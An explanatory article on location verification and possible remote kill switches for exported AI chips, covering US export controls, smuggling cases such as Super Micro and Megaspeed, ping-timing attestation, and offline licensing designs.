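# Location Verification on AI Chips and the Question of Government Kill Switches

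## Why do US lawmakers want to know where exported AI chips are?

Location verification is any method of checking that a chip is where its exporter or owner says it is. Members of the US Congress want to make it compulsory for exported AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models in data centres, because smugglers have moved large numbers of them into China in breach of US law. Their main proposal is the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025. Nvidia, the US company whose chips are at the centre of the dispute, objects to any feature that would let an outsider shut down its chips. China's internet regulator has accused Nvidia of selling chips that outsiders can already track and shut down. Much of the argument is about whether somebody else could also turn off a chip that can prove its location.

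### The chips and the export rules

An AI chip does huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time, which suits the arithmetic AI models need, while an ordinary processor works through a few instruction streams very quickly. Nvidia developed its AI chips from graphics processing units (GPUs), which it first built for computer games. Only a few companies can manufacture such chips, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), and the specialised memory they need is in short supply.

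The number of chips matters because developers of frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) train each model on many thousands of connected chips, and then need more to serve its users. Chips are also one of the few parts of AI that a government can hope to control at a port, because they have to be physically shipped, while anyone can copy software or a research paper across a border in seconds. Analysts usually count chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100.

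US export controls limit which goods may legally go to which countries and users. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs them. Since 2022, exporters have needed a BIS licence to send the most powerful chips to China, and BIS has refused those licences by default, according to the *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from the non-profit research group C4ADS. The rule also covers servers containing the chips, and it covers re-export, which means sending goods onward from a third country. A server can therefore leave California lawfully for an approved buyer in Malaysia, but that buyer would break the rule by shipping it to Shenzhen without a licence. Moving a lawfully exported chip to a place or user that its authorisation does not allow is usually called diversion.

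US limits on which AI chips can be sold to China have changed several times. The Commerce Department tightened the rules in October 2023 and in April 2025 added a licence requirement for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the stronger H200, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. In January 2026 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule allowing case-by-case licences for chips up to about that level, which excludes Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that the rule could permit up to a million chips, but Erich Grunewald, a researcher on chip smuggling, estimated in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed,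 and export controls?* (2026) that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China. According to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, BIS imposed licence requirements on 16 November 2026 on chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, after reports linked Chinese imports of restricted chips to companies in the first two countries.

### How chips leave the approved route

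An AI chip can pass through several companies between the factory and the data centre. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), some customers buy from Nvidia, some from server builders such as Super Micro or Dell, and others from small resellers around the world that get their stock from a few big distributors. Nvidia and the server builders are liable for what happens after a resale only if they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the goods. They must ask questions when an order shows warning signs, and they may not deliberately avoid learning the answers. Foreign resellers are also liable under US law, but enforcing the law against them is harder because investigators may need company records and site access that only a foreign government can secure.

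The largest prosecution so far shows how a diverter can use this structure. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro: its co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw; a manager in its Taiwan office, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang; and a broker, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged scheme. Liaw and Chang, working with brokers who had customers in China, directed a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as though for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan to that company, which had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. False documents named the company as the end user. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and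 at least $510 million worth went to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025.

The defendants allegedly filled a rented warehouse with thousands of dummy servers, non-working replicas of machines that had already left for China, to get through an audit by Super Micro's own compliance staff in August 2025. Before a later Commerce Department inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker loosening labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them onto the dummies and their boxes. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin reported in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) that Liaw denies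 the charges. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, and Chang was a fugitive when they announced the case.

Smaller schemes follow the same pattern. In a Florida case, prosecutors alleged that two men set up a fake property company in Tampa and used it to send 400 Nvidia A100s, an older chip, to China through Thailand and Malaysia (Fortune, May 2026). Malaysia has required permits for shipments of US AI chips since 2025. In October 2026, it intercepted $12.2 million worth of servers declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

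Paperwork misses such schemes because it records only what the parties chose to declare. BIS's filings show total shipments over time rather than what a building contains today, and the general record-keeping rules do not require owners to keep inventory logs. A site visit provides better evidence, but it covers one building on one day, and an inspector who reads stickers has to trust that they are accurate. Visits are also expensive. Avellar and Grunewald describe BIS as short of money and dependent on outdated technology, and they doubt that the $450 million the administration has requested for the bureau for 2027 would be enough.

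Even an audit can leave the location of exported chips in dispute. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out computing power, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request, Grunewald writes, it found about 86,000. Nvidia later said that visits to more warehouses had accounted for "substantially" all of the rest, but did not say how many chips it found there. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. A year later, outsiders still cannot say where some 50,000 chips were on the day of the audit. Location verification is meant to answer this kind of question.

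Location verification would not resolve every question about Megaspeed, which also rented chips in Southeast Asian data centres to Alibaba and other Chinese firms over the internet. Days before the November rules, Grunewald wrote that such renting was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. A perfect location check would show those chips where they were supposed to be. Critics of the Chip Security Act, whose case appears in CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, argue that a chip in Singapore could be used by an American university or a Chinese military contractor, and its location would be the same.

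### How many chips

The most detailed public estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) put the AI computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be roughly a third of China's total.

Epoch AI's headline estimate of how many chips have been smuggled into China combines two estimates, with more weight on the first. The first starts with twelve cases of alleged diversion, taken from indictments and news investigations, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduced this total to account for allegations that may be false or inflated, then scaled it up to include undetected smuggling, assuming that between 10 and 80 per cent of smuggling is detected. This gave a median of about 530,000. For the second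 estimate, Epoch multiplied the likely number of grey-market sellers in China by the likely volume each one handles, then added an allowance for buyers who import without a middleman. This gave about 700,000.

Epoch AI's estimate has two main weaknesses. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for almost nine-tenths of the computing power in the listed cases, and Nvidia disputes that the Megaspeed chips are missing (Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China). The detection rate, which strongly affects the result, is an informed guess based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Earlier estimates are similar but not independent of Epoch AI's. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone. The newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work to reach 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025,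 and Epoch AI drew on it for its count of sellers.

Customs records provide more independent support. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but doesn't prove it, because such gaps can have innocent causes, such as goods changing destination on the way. CNAS (2025), the same Washington think tank, also searched three Chinese shopping sites and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers claimed a total stock equal to about 100,000 H100s, but the CNAS researchers thought those numbers were unreliable.

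US lawmakers care about how much of China's computing power comes from smuggled chips. The 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled were about 3 per cent of the global stock, but their share of China's computing power was roughly ten times as large. Nvidia has called the smuggling "a drop in the bucket", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, which is a reasonable description of the global share.

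By the end of 2026, the smuggling of AI chips was no longer in dispute. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said for years that there was no evidence of it, but on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) described this as his first such acknowledgement. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows anger from both parties. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, complained of smuggling, third-country intermediaries and remote access, and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, spoke of the Chinese military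 using American AI technology against the United States. The Super Micro indictment had already increased support for the chip security bill in the House, where a committee approved it a week after the indictment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

### What a chip can prove about itself

A technical check is appealing because it can rely on a secret number inside the chip, which is harder to move than a sticker. Chips already use such numbers to check their firmware, the low-level software that starts and runs them. A chip normally accepts new firmware only if the manufacturer has signed it using a pair of linked numbers called keys. The manufacturer uses a secret private key to compute a signature for one exact file, and the chip checks that signature with a public key, which cannot produce signatures. In attestation, the chip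 signs and another computer checks. Each modern AI chip contains its own private key, so a distant computer can send it a fresh random number, receive that number back with the chip's signature, and confirm which chip answered. A dummy server would fail this check because it has no key.

Attestation establishes which chip is responding, but finding that chip's location takes a further step. Avellar and Grunewald expect manufacturers to add location checks to existing chips through a signed firmware update, so whoever controls the signing key can change what a chip does after it is sold, provided the update is installed. Most of the disagreement starts with what else such an update could add.

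### Four different powers

Tracking a chip and controlling it are separate powers, though people on every side of the debate tend to talk as if one came with the other. Someone might hold four such powers over a chip in another person's data centre.

| Power | What it involves | Effect on the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing | Someone can establish where the chip is | It keeps working |
| Reporting | The holder of that knowledge passes it to a government | It keeps working, though officials may investigate its owner |
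| Preset refusal | The chip checks a condition fixed in advance, and the condition fails | It stops or slows down without an order from anyone |
| Disabling on command | Someone elsewhere sends an order | It stops at a moment of that person's choosing |

Going from knowing where a chip is to reporting its location is mostly a legal step. A manufacturer or data-centre owner may want the location for its own purposes, and a statute or licence condition can then oblige it to share that information. Making a chip refuse to run after that requires engineering, because the chip or its firmware must be able to halt the work.

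The third power includes geofencing, which stops or slows a chip outside an approved area, and offline licensing, which lets a chip work only while it holds a valid, signed licence that expires after a set time. A kill switch lets someone other than the owner stop a chip from working or sharply limit it. Disabling a chip on command is the clearest example, but the third power can also become a kill switch. Only someone who moves the chip can trigger a geofence with a permanent boundary, but an outsider who can redraw the boundary can stop a chip that has never moved. Whoever renews an offline licence can also stop the chip by withholding a renewal and waiting for the current licence to expire.

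A backdoor is a way into a system that bypasses its normal protections and that the owner has not agreed to. It has no row in the table because the term describes how someone gets in, not what they can do afterwards. A hidden function that let a stranger read a chip's location would be a backdoor even if it could never stop the chip. A kill switch would not be a backdoor if the buyer had accepted it in the sales contract.

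## How can a chip's location be checked from far away?

The most practical way to estimate a running chip's location remotely is to send it a message and time the reply. Signals take time to travel, so a fast reply can only come from nearby. Network engineers call such a message a ping, and ping-based location verification combines the timing with the signed proof of identity that modern AI chips can already give. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne adapted the idea to AI chips in 2024 in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank where Grunewald works. Most earlier schemes came from cloud storage, where customers wanted to know whether a provider had breached its contract by moving their data to a cheaper country.

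### One ping, step by step

The check uses a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place. For a chip that should be in Malaysia, the landmark might be in Singapore. The server sends the chip a random number and starts a timer. The chip signs the number with its private key, as in any attestation, and sends it back. When the reply arrives, the server stops the timer and checks the signature. According to Edgeless Systems, a security software company, Nvidia burns a unique private key into every H100 during production and issues a certificate for the matching public key.

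Without the random number, a recording of an old answer would pass for a new one, and without the signature, any machine could answer in the chip's place. The server times the whole trip, so the measurement doesn't depend on the chip's clock.

An AI chip usually sends and receives internet messages through the ordinary processor in the same machine. An implementation plan with no named author and the same title as the IAPS paper, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, therefore specifies that that processor may pass on the AI chip's signature but must not be able to produce one.

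### From milliseconds to kilometres

Light in a glass fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in empty space. Let t be the round-trip time that the server measured, v the speed of the signal, and D the straight-line distance between server and chip. The signal went out and came back, so it covered at least 2D. In time t it cannot have covered more than v × t. So 2D is at most v × t, and therefore:

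D ≤ v × t / 2

With v at 200 km per millisecond, every millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 100 km of distance.

Suppose a chip that should be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from Singapore, answers the Singapore server in 5 ms. The chip is then at most 500 km from the server. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, and light in fibre would take about 20 ms to get there and back, so the chip cannot be in China. The shortest possible round trip to Kuala Lumpur takes 3 ms. Bends in the cable, network equipment and signing would account for the other 2 ms.

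The clock runs while the chip signs, so a chip that took 10 ms to sign would add 1,000 km to the result. The checker could subtract a known signing time, but only if nobody can make the chip sign faster than that.

The 5 ms reply doesn't show that the chip is in Malaysia, because a 500 km circle around Singapore also includes Singapore and a large part of the Indonesian island of Sumatra. One timing places the chip only within a disc centred on the landmark. *The Chip Security Act* (2026), a paper by the advocacy group ASF and GeoComply, a company that sells location checks, describes how timings from more landmarks narrow this down. Each timing gives its own disc, and the chip must be where all the discs overlap. That area can still be hundreds of kilometres wide, and the method never gives an address.

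A disc is often precise enough for export controls, which depend on whether the chip could be in a restricted country. A landmark in Singapore can rule out mainland China if the reply arrives in less than about 20 ms. This is harder when a restricted country is close. IAPS puts Seoul about 600 km from Qingdao in China, and the Polish city of Gdansk about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. By the same arithmetic, a landmark in Seoul would need a reply within 6 ms to rule out Qingdao, and one in Gdansk would need a reply within 1 ms to rule out Kaliningrad. IAPS therefore thought that several landmarks would be enough for all of South America, while a single landmark in East Asia might cover only one big city or subregion.

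The coarseness of these location checks helps owners who don't want to publish where their data centres are. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a version in which the device takes the measurements and proves only that it is inside an allowed area, without revealing even an approximate position.

### Why a slow reply proves nothing

IAPS applied this calculation to real ping times between data centres. In its hypothetical case, a Japanese company buys a controlled chip, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. If the chip is in Tokyo, the round trip to Osaka takes about 9.3 ms, which puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka and rules out China. (Part of North Korea is also within that distance, but IAPS thought it very unlikely that a chip there could reach Osaka so quickly.) If the company resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the round trip takes about 48.5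 ms, which only puts the chip within 4,848 km. That area includes Japan and most of China, so the timing cannot show whether the chip has left Japan.

Slow replies also have many innocent causes. Internet traffic follows commercial agreements between networks and rarely takes the shortest path. IAPS traced a packet from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 km via Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki, although Moscow and New York are about 7,500 km apart. It also found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai averaged 356 ms, slightly more than one between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. A reply after 356 ms shows only that the chip is within 35,600 km, which rules out no location because no two points on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart.

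An owner can also slow a reply on purpose, but this only makes the disc bigger. Delaying replies from a chip in Shenzhen makes it look farther from Singapore, when the owner needs it to look nearer. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) adds that deliberate slowing would probably produce a suspiciously wide area, perhaps the whole globe, which could give a regulator reason to investigate.

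ASF and GeoComply write that making a chip appear closer than it is would be "physically impossible". IAPS is rightly more careful, because some links carry signals faster than glass fibre does. The true limit is the speed of light in empty space, about 300 km per millisecond. If a checker uses that figure, the 5 ms reply from Malaysia allows a distance of 750 km, which still excludes China, but the radius of every disc grows by half. After some trials with real ping times, IAPS guessed that correctly located chips might then fail to prove their location in more than half of cases.

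A checker can also get a more precise but less certain answer by estimating the chip's probable distance, rather than its maximum possible distance, from records of how long messages usually take in that region. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes one such method, which uses past measurements to draw a probability map for each landmark and then picks the location that best fits all the maps. This gives a much smaller area. But it relies on the network behaving as usual, so an unusually direct connection could make a chip look nearer than it is. Published accuracy figures for location checks often come from such estimates, which lack the simple bound's physical guarantee.

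### What the tests have found

The most detailed measurements on AI chips come from *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026). Alpay and Alpay rented GPUs from cloud providers and checked whether the machines were where the providers claimed. They used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices with published positions, as landmarks. They also tested each result against decoys, which were data-centre locations elsewhere in the world that the method should reject.

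| Machine | Landmarks used | Radius of the tightest disc | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 168 | 79 km | Within 44 km of the claimed site; all 11 decoys rejected |
| Nvidia V100 (an older chip) | 167 | 298 km | Within 270 km of the claimed site; all 11 decoys rejected |
| A machine in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | Nine false locations rejected, but Reykjavik accepted |

The distance to the nearest landmark explains most of the difference between the two results. One device answered the B200 in 0.79 ms, and that timing alone produced the 79 km disc. The V100 had almost as many landmarks, but none as close. In the B200 test, Alpay and Alpay also discarded one landmark that reported an impossibly short round trip, apparently because its owner had registered it in the wrong place. A checking network therefore has to verify its landmarks, for example by having them time one another,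 as ASF and GeoComply propose.

These results show that the geometry works, but they leave out the hard part because nobody was trying to cheat. Three machines are also too few to give a failure rate. The B200's timed replies came from a network port on the host computer, and Alpay and Alpay identified the GPU separately by measuring small timing patterns inside it. An export check would depend on timing a signed answer from the chip, which they did not do.

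The demonstrations on H100s did use the chip's own identity, but far fewer details are available about them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported a successful demonstration with landmarks on Google's cloud service, and Avellar and Grunewald call the H100 prototype "rudimentary". Neither gives an accuracy figure or a failure rate. *The Chip Security Act*, by CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says that the method can place a chip within about 50 miles (80 km), but doesn't describe a test behind this figure. The figure is close to the B200 result and far better than the V100 one, so it is probably realistic for a chip near a landmark and too optimistic elsewhere. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*, Nvidia has also built optional software that estimates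 a chip's location from communication delays to Nvidia's servers, and a company official compared its accuracy to that of other internet-based services.

Research on ordinary computers has found similar distances. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) describes a working service that located machines to within 100 km across much of its coverage area, which focused on the United States. The service is designed to tolerate some dishonest landmarks. The unsigned implementation plan cites about the same accuracy for a European study with 80 landmarks. IAPS mentions a method whose median error was below 10 km where landmarks were plentiful and well placed, and gives a range of 10 to 1,000 km for timing methods in general.

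A test against people trying to cheat would be more informative than another demonstration. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* announces such a test on 16 H100s at a government-funded research institute. The institute will plan the attacks without showing them to Lucid first, and both sides have promised to publish failures. One goal is to detect an unauthorised change of location, though the announcement doesn't specify whether this will involve timed pings. The project is due to run for 18 months and has no results yet.

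### Other ways of finding a chip

Satellite positioning is far more precise than timing. IAPS puts the precision of GPS at about 3 to 100 metres. But the signals often don't get through the walls of a data centre, and the chip would depend on whatever signal its owner let it receive. Civilian GPS is also easy to fake, and researchers have done so with about $200 of equipment. An IP address, the number used to route internet traffic to a machine, costs almost nothing to look up. Krishnan, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads* that owners can disguise it just as cheaply.

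Avellar and Grunewald compare timed pings with methods that rely on people and paperwork. A visiting inspector can see which building the chips are in. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the equipment runs and to look for signs of tampering on labels. For the strongest evidence, they suggest having a switched-on chip sign a message during the visit.

Inventories are cheaper, but BIS requires them only from certain approved data centres, which must keep logs and report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald also propose random return requests, in which BIS would pick a serial number and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate. Data centres already replace faulty chips, so removing one is routine. The embassy would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a fake.

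| Method | Precision | Cost | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | About 3–100 m | Needs a receiver and an antenna with a clear signal | Poor indoors and easy to fake |
| IP address | Varies with the quality of public records | Almost nothing | Easy to disguise |
| Timed pings | Tens to hundreds of km with good landmarks | Under $1 million for firmware, then $2.5–12.5 million a year for servers | Rated high by Avellar and Grunewald; works only on connected chips |
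| On-site audit | The exact rack | Travel and staff time for every visit | Rated high; covers one site at one time |
| Live video inspection | A building or rack | Less than a visit | Rated medium; vulnerable to staged or AI-generated footage |
| Inventories and shipping records | The address on the form | Low, and software can do much of the reading | Shipping-document checks rated low; owners can falsify records |
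| Random return request | Shows that one chip was near the collection point | Shipping, storage and trained staff | Rated high, but only for the chips that BIS requests |

Avellar and Grunewald based these ratings on judgement, not tests. Their "high" rating for timed pings looks generous. They define "high" as difficult to evade even for well-funded groups with state backing, yet they also write that malicious actors can evade the method, and IAPS expected that sophisticated adversaries would probably succeed in evading it. The rating seems fair for a small broker or a shell company that can't afford specialist equipment. Nobody has published evidence on whether a state-backed buyer could evade the method.

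The cost estimates are also rough. In 2024 IAPS estimated that several dozen landmarks would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The figure of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year assumes 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. Even the top of that range is less than 3 per cent of the budget the administration has requested for BIS. It would pay for daily checks on every connected chip, which no team of inspectors could do. Avellar and Grunewald would check chips by ping first and send people only where something looked wrong.

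### Where the check runs out

The check can be trusted only if the chip's key stays secret. If somebody copied the key, another machine in the approved country could answer for a chip that had left. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this the main security problem for location checks. ASF and GeoComply describe the key as "unextractable". James Petrie, a hardware security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, made the weaker claim to AI Frontiers that the key sits on the chip itself and that removing it would take highly specialised tools.

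Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, are less confident, because Nvidia did not design these protections to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. They propose to identify the chip instead by the physical differences that manufacturing leaves between chips. Their program makes the chip's processing units race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it forms a pattern that differs from chip to chip. The server sends a new starting number for each check, which changes the pattern so that an old answer can't be reused.

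Tee and Happel ran the program ten times on each of 24 H200s, with two starting numbers. A single new run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time. They have not yet shown that the patterns stay the same as a chip ages, heats up or moves, or that they remain distinct among many thousands of chips. Timing is also an obstacle, because each run took about 2.9 seconds and a variation of 10 ms, about a third of one per cent, would make the location uncertain by 1,000 km.

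A chip that is switched off or disconnected cannot respond, so the method misses diversion during shipping and storage, as Avellar and Grunewald point out. In the Super Micro case, the servers allegedly went to China in boxes soon after they reached Southeast Asia. No landmark could have timed their responses on the way, and if they had never connected from China either, the only evidence would have been missing responses. Those are useful only to someone who knows which chips should be responding, which is why IAPS wanted a central registry of chips, their owners and their expected locations. Some data centres also keep their machines off the internet for good security reasons, and they would need audits or inventories instead.

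Location checks are harder to add to chips that have already been sold. Many of these chips have the necessary keys, but somebody has to install the update, and smugglers have a strong incentive not to. Older models also have weaker support for attestation. In December 2025 Nvidia planned to offer its own location feature on Blackwell chips first and was still examining options for the two previous generations, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. A new requirement would therefore work best on future exports and do little about the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have probably already moved. It also wouldn't affect Chinese companies that lawfully rent chips in Malaysia or Singapore, because those chips would pass the location check.

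Nothing happens to a chip when it fails the check. The landmark's operator can report the chip's identity and reply time, but timing a reply does not let anyone switch the chip off.

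## What would it take to switch off a chip remotely?

To be switched off remotely, a chip needs a way to halt its own work and a rule for when to halt. The trigger could be an order from outside, a failed location check, an expired licence or out-of-date firmware. Milder designs slow the chip down or limit its links to other chips. Some of these methods act within seconds while others take weeks, and only some work on a machine with no internet connection.

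| Design | What the chip needs | Who holds the key | Works on a disconnected machine? | How fast it acts | Can a manufacturer add it to chips already sold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disable command | Code that accepts a signed order and halts the chip | Whoever may give the order | No | Seconds after the order arrives | Yes, by firmware update |
| Geofencing | A trustworthy location result and a way to halt | Whoever certifies the location or sets the boundary | Only if a missing result also stops the chip | At the next check | Yes, by firmware update |
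| Offline licensing | A usage meter, a record of used licences and a way to halt | The licence issuer | Yes | When the current licence runs out | Probably, if the chip has suitable protected memory |
| Limits on speed or links | An enforced cap on computing or data transfer | Whoever may change the cap | Yes, once the cap is in place | At once for a fixed cap | Speed perhaps; link caps remain unproven |
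| Refusing updates or support | Nothing new, unless the chip requires current firmware | The manufacturer | Yes | Slowly, or at a deadline if current firmware is compulsory | Yes |

The table assumes that the owner has installed the necessary firmware and has not tampered with it.

### Why most designs avoid a direct order

The manufacturer would add a firmware routine that accepts a stop order, checks its signature against a stored public key, and halts the chip. Without the signature check, anyone who could reach the chip over the network could stop it. The chip would also have to record the order somewhere the owner can't erase, or a restart would undo it.

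A remote shutdown order works only if it reaches the chip, and an owner can block it with a firewall or by unplugging a cable. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, rejects direct orders because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded, disconnected chip in an unknown place. A smuggler can arrange those conditions fairly easily, but a cloud company has to keep its machines online to serve customers, so a disable command would threaten the company more than the smuggler.

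Petrie's alternative is a dead man's switch, which stops the chip unless approval keeps arriving. The owner then gains nothing by blocking messages.

### Geofencing

A geofence connects a location check to a way of halting the chip. In the ping-based check, the landmark server calculates how far away the chip could be, and the chip doesn't need the result. For a geofence, the server has to send a signed result back, or the chip has to work out its own location. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* considers both having an outside authority act on a chip's location and having the chip restrict itself. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes geofencing through firmware. It presents such features as a way to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, not as perfect security.

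The designer has to decide what the chip does when no location result arrives. If it keeps running, its owner can defeat the geofence by disconnecting the chip from the network, but if it stops, a broken cable or a failed landmark server will also shut it down. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, describes a strict form of geofencing called region locking, which disables a chip whenever nobody can verify its location.

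Region locking would make errors in the location check much more serious. IAPS guesses that more than half of correctly located chips might fail the most cautious version of that check. That error rate would be a nuisance if a failure only prompted an email to the owner, but it would make the system unusable if a failure stopped the chip.

### How offline licensing works

Two research organisations set out versions of offline licensing in January 2024. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed a hardened security module for every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from working if its firmware was out of date or if it lacked a valid licence where the rules required one.

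RAND's working paper, whose abstract appears in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, discussed two mechanisms that could limit how buyers use US-designed chips. According to Ansari, under the paper's version of offline licensing, a chip with an expired licence would drop to 1 per cent of its normal performance.

In April 2024, Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update. Each licence is a small file containing an allowance of computing, the identity of one chip and a licence number, with a regulator's signature. The chip handles it as follows:

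1. When the chip starts, it looks in its memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance makes sense, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key.
3. If everything matches, the chip records the licence number, so that nobody can use the licence twice, and adds the allowance to a meter.
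4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it returns an error message and does no more computing.

Petrie measures the allowance in clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. Every AI chip can count them, and they track running time closely. His sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under six days on a chip running at 2 billion cycles a second.

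The chip doesn't have to connect to the internet to renew its licence. An owner with an isolated data centre could collect the chips' identity numbers, email them to the regulator from another computer, and carry the new licences back in. Isolation therefore blocks a disable command, but the chips would still stop working if their licences expired.

Petrie's scheme uses two signing keys. The regulator signs licences with one, and the manufacturer signs the firmware with the other. The firmware contains the regulator's public key, so the manufacturer could replace that key, or remove the licence check, by issuing new firmware. Anyone who stole the manufacturer's key could do the same on any chip that accepted the altered firmware.

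The proposals differ on who should issue licences. Petrie wants a regulator to decide, because a manufacturer might approve licences just to avoid bad publicity, though he would let manufacturers distribute them. CNAS allows either a manufacturer or a regulator, and *Superintelligence Strategy* gives the job to the "compute provider". The choice determines who can stop the chips, even if the licence file and the code that reads it are identical.

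The chip's memory also affects how quickly it can be switched off. Petrie would record used licences in fuses that firmware can blow but nobody can restore, and he guessed that existing chips might have tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used one fuse, a chip with 60 spare fuses could accept a licence a month for five years. A restart discards the rest of the current licence, so frequent restarts would use up the fuses sooner. If chips have few spare fuses, the issuer has to make each licence last longer, and then has to wait longer for the chips to stop.

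A chip without suitable memory could instead send the regulator a new random number each time it started and wait for a signed reply. The owner couldn't reuse an old reply, but would need the regulator's approval after every restart.

### Ten thousand chips without a renewal

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips that run continuously on 30-day licences. The expiry dates are spread evenly, so about 333 licences run out each day, and normally each chip gets a new one just in time. Then the issuer stops renewing. If N is the number of chips, T the length of a licence in days and t the number of days since the last renewal, the number of dark chips is:

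N × t / T, until t reaches T

After 15 days, 5,000 chips (10,000 × 15 / 30) have shut off. After 30 days, all 10,000 have shut off without anyone sending a command.

An outage at the issuer has the same effect. The servers might fail, an attacker might take them offline, or a government office might close during a budget dispute. In each case the chips receive no new licences and their meters keep counting down. A three-day outage would stop 1,000 chips. They could restart once the issuer sent new licences.

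Renewing licences early gives the data centre some protection. If each chip gets a new 30-day licence to replace the old one when 10 days are left, it always has between 10 and 30 days remaining.

| Days without renewals | Dark chips if they renew at expiry | Dark chips if they renew with 10 days left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 10 | 3,333 | 0 |
| 15 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| 20 | 6,667 | 5,000 |
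| 30 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

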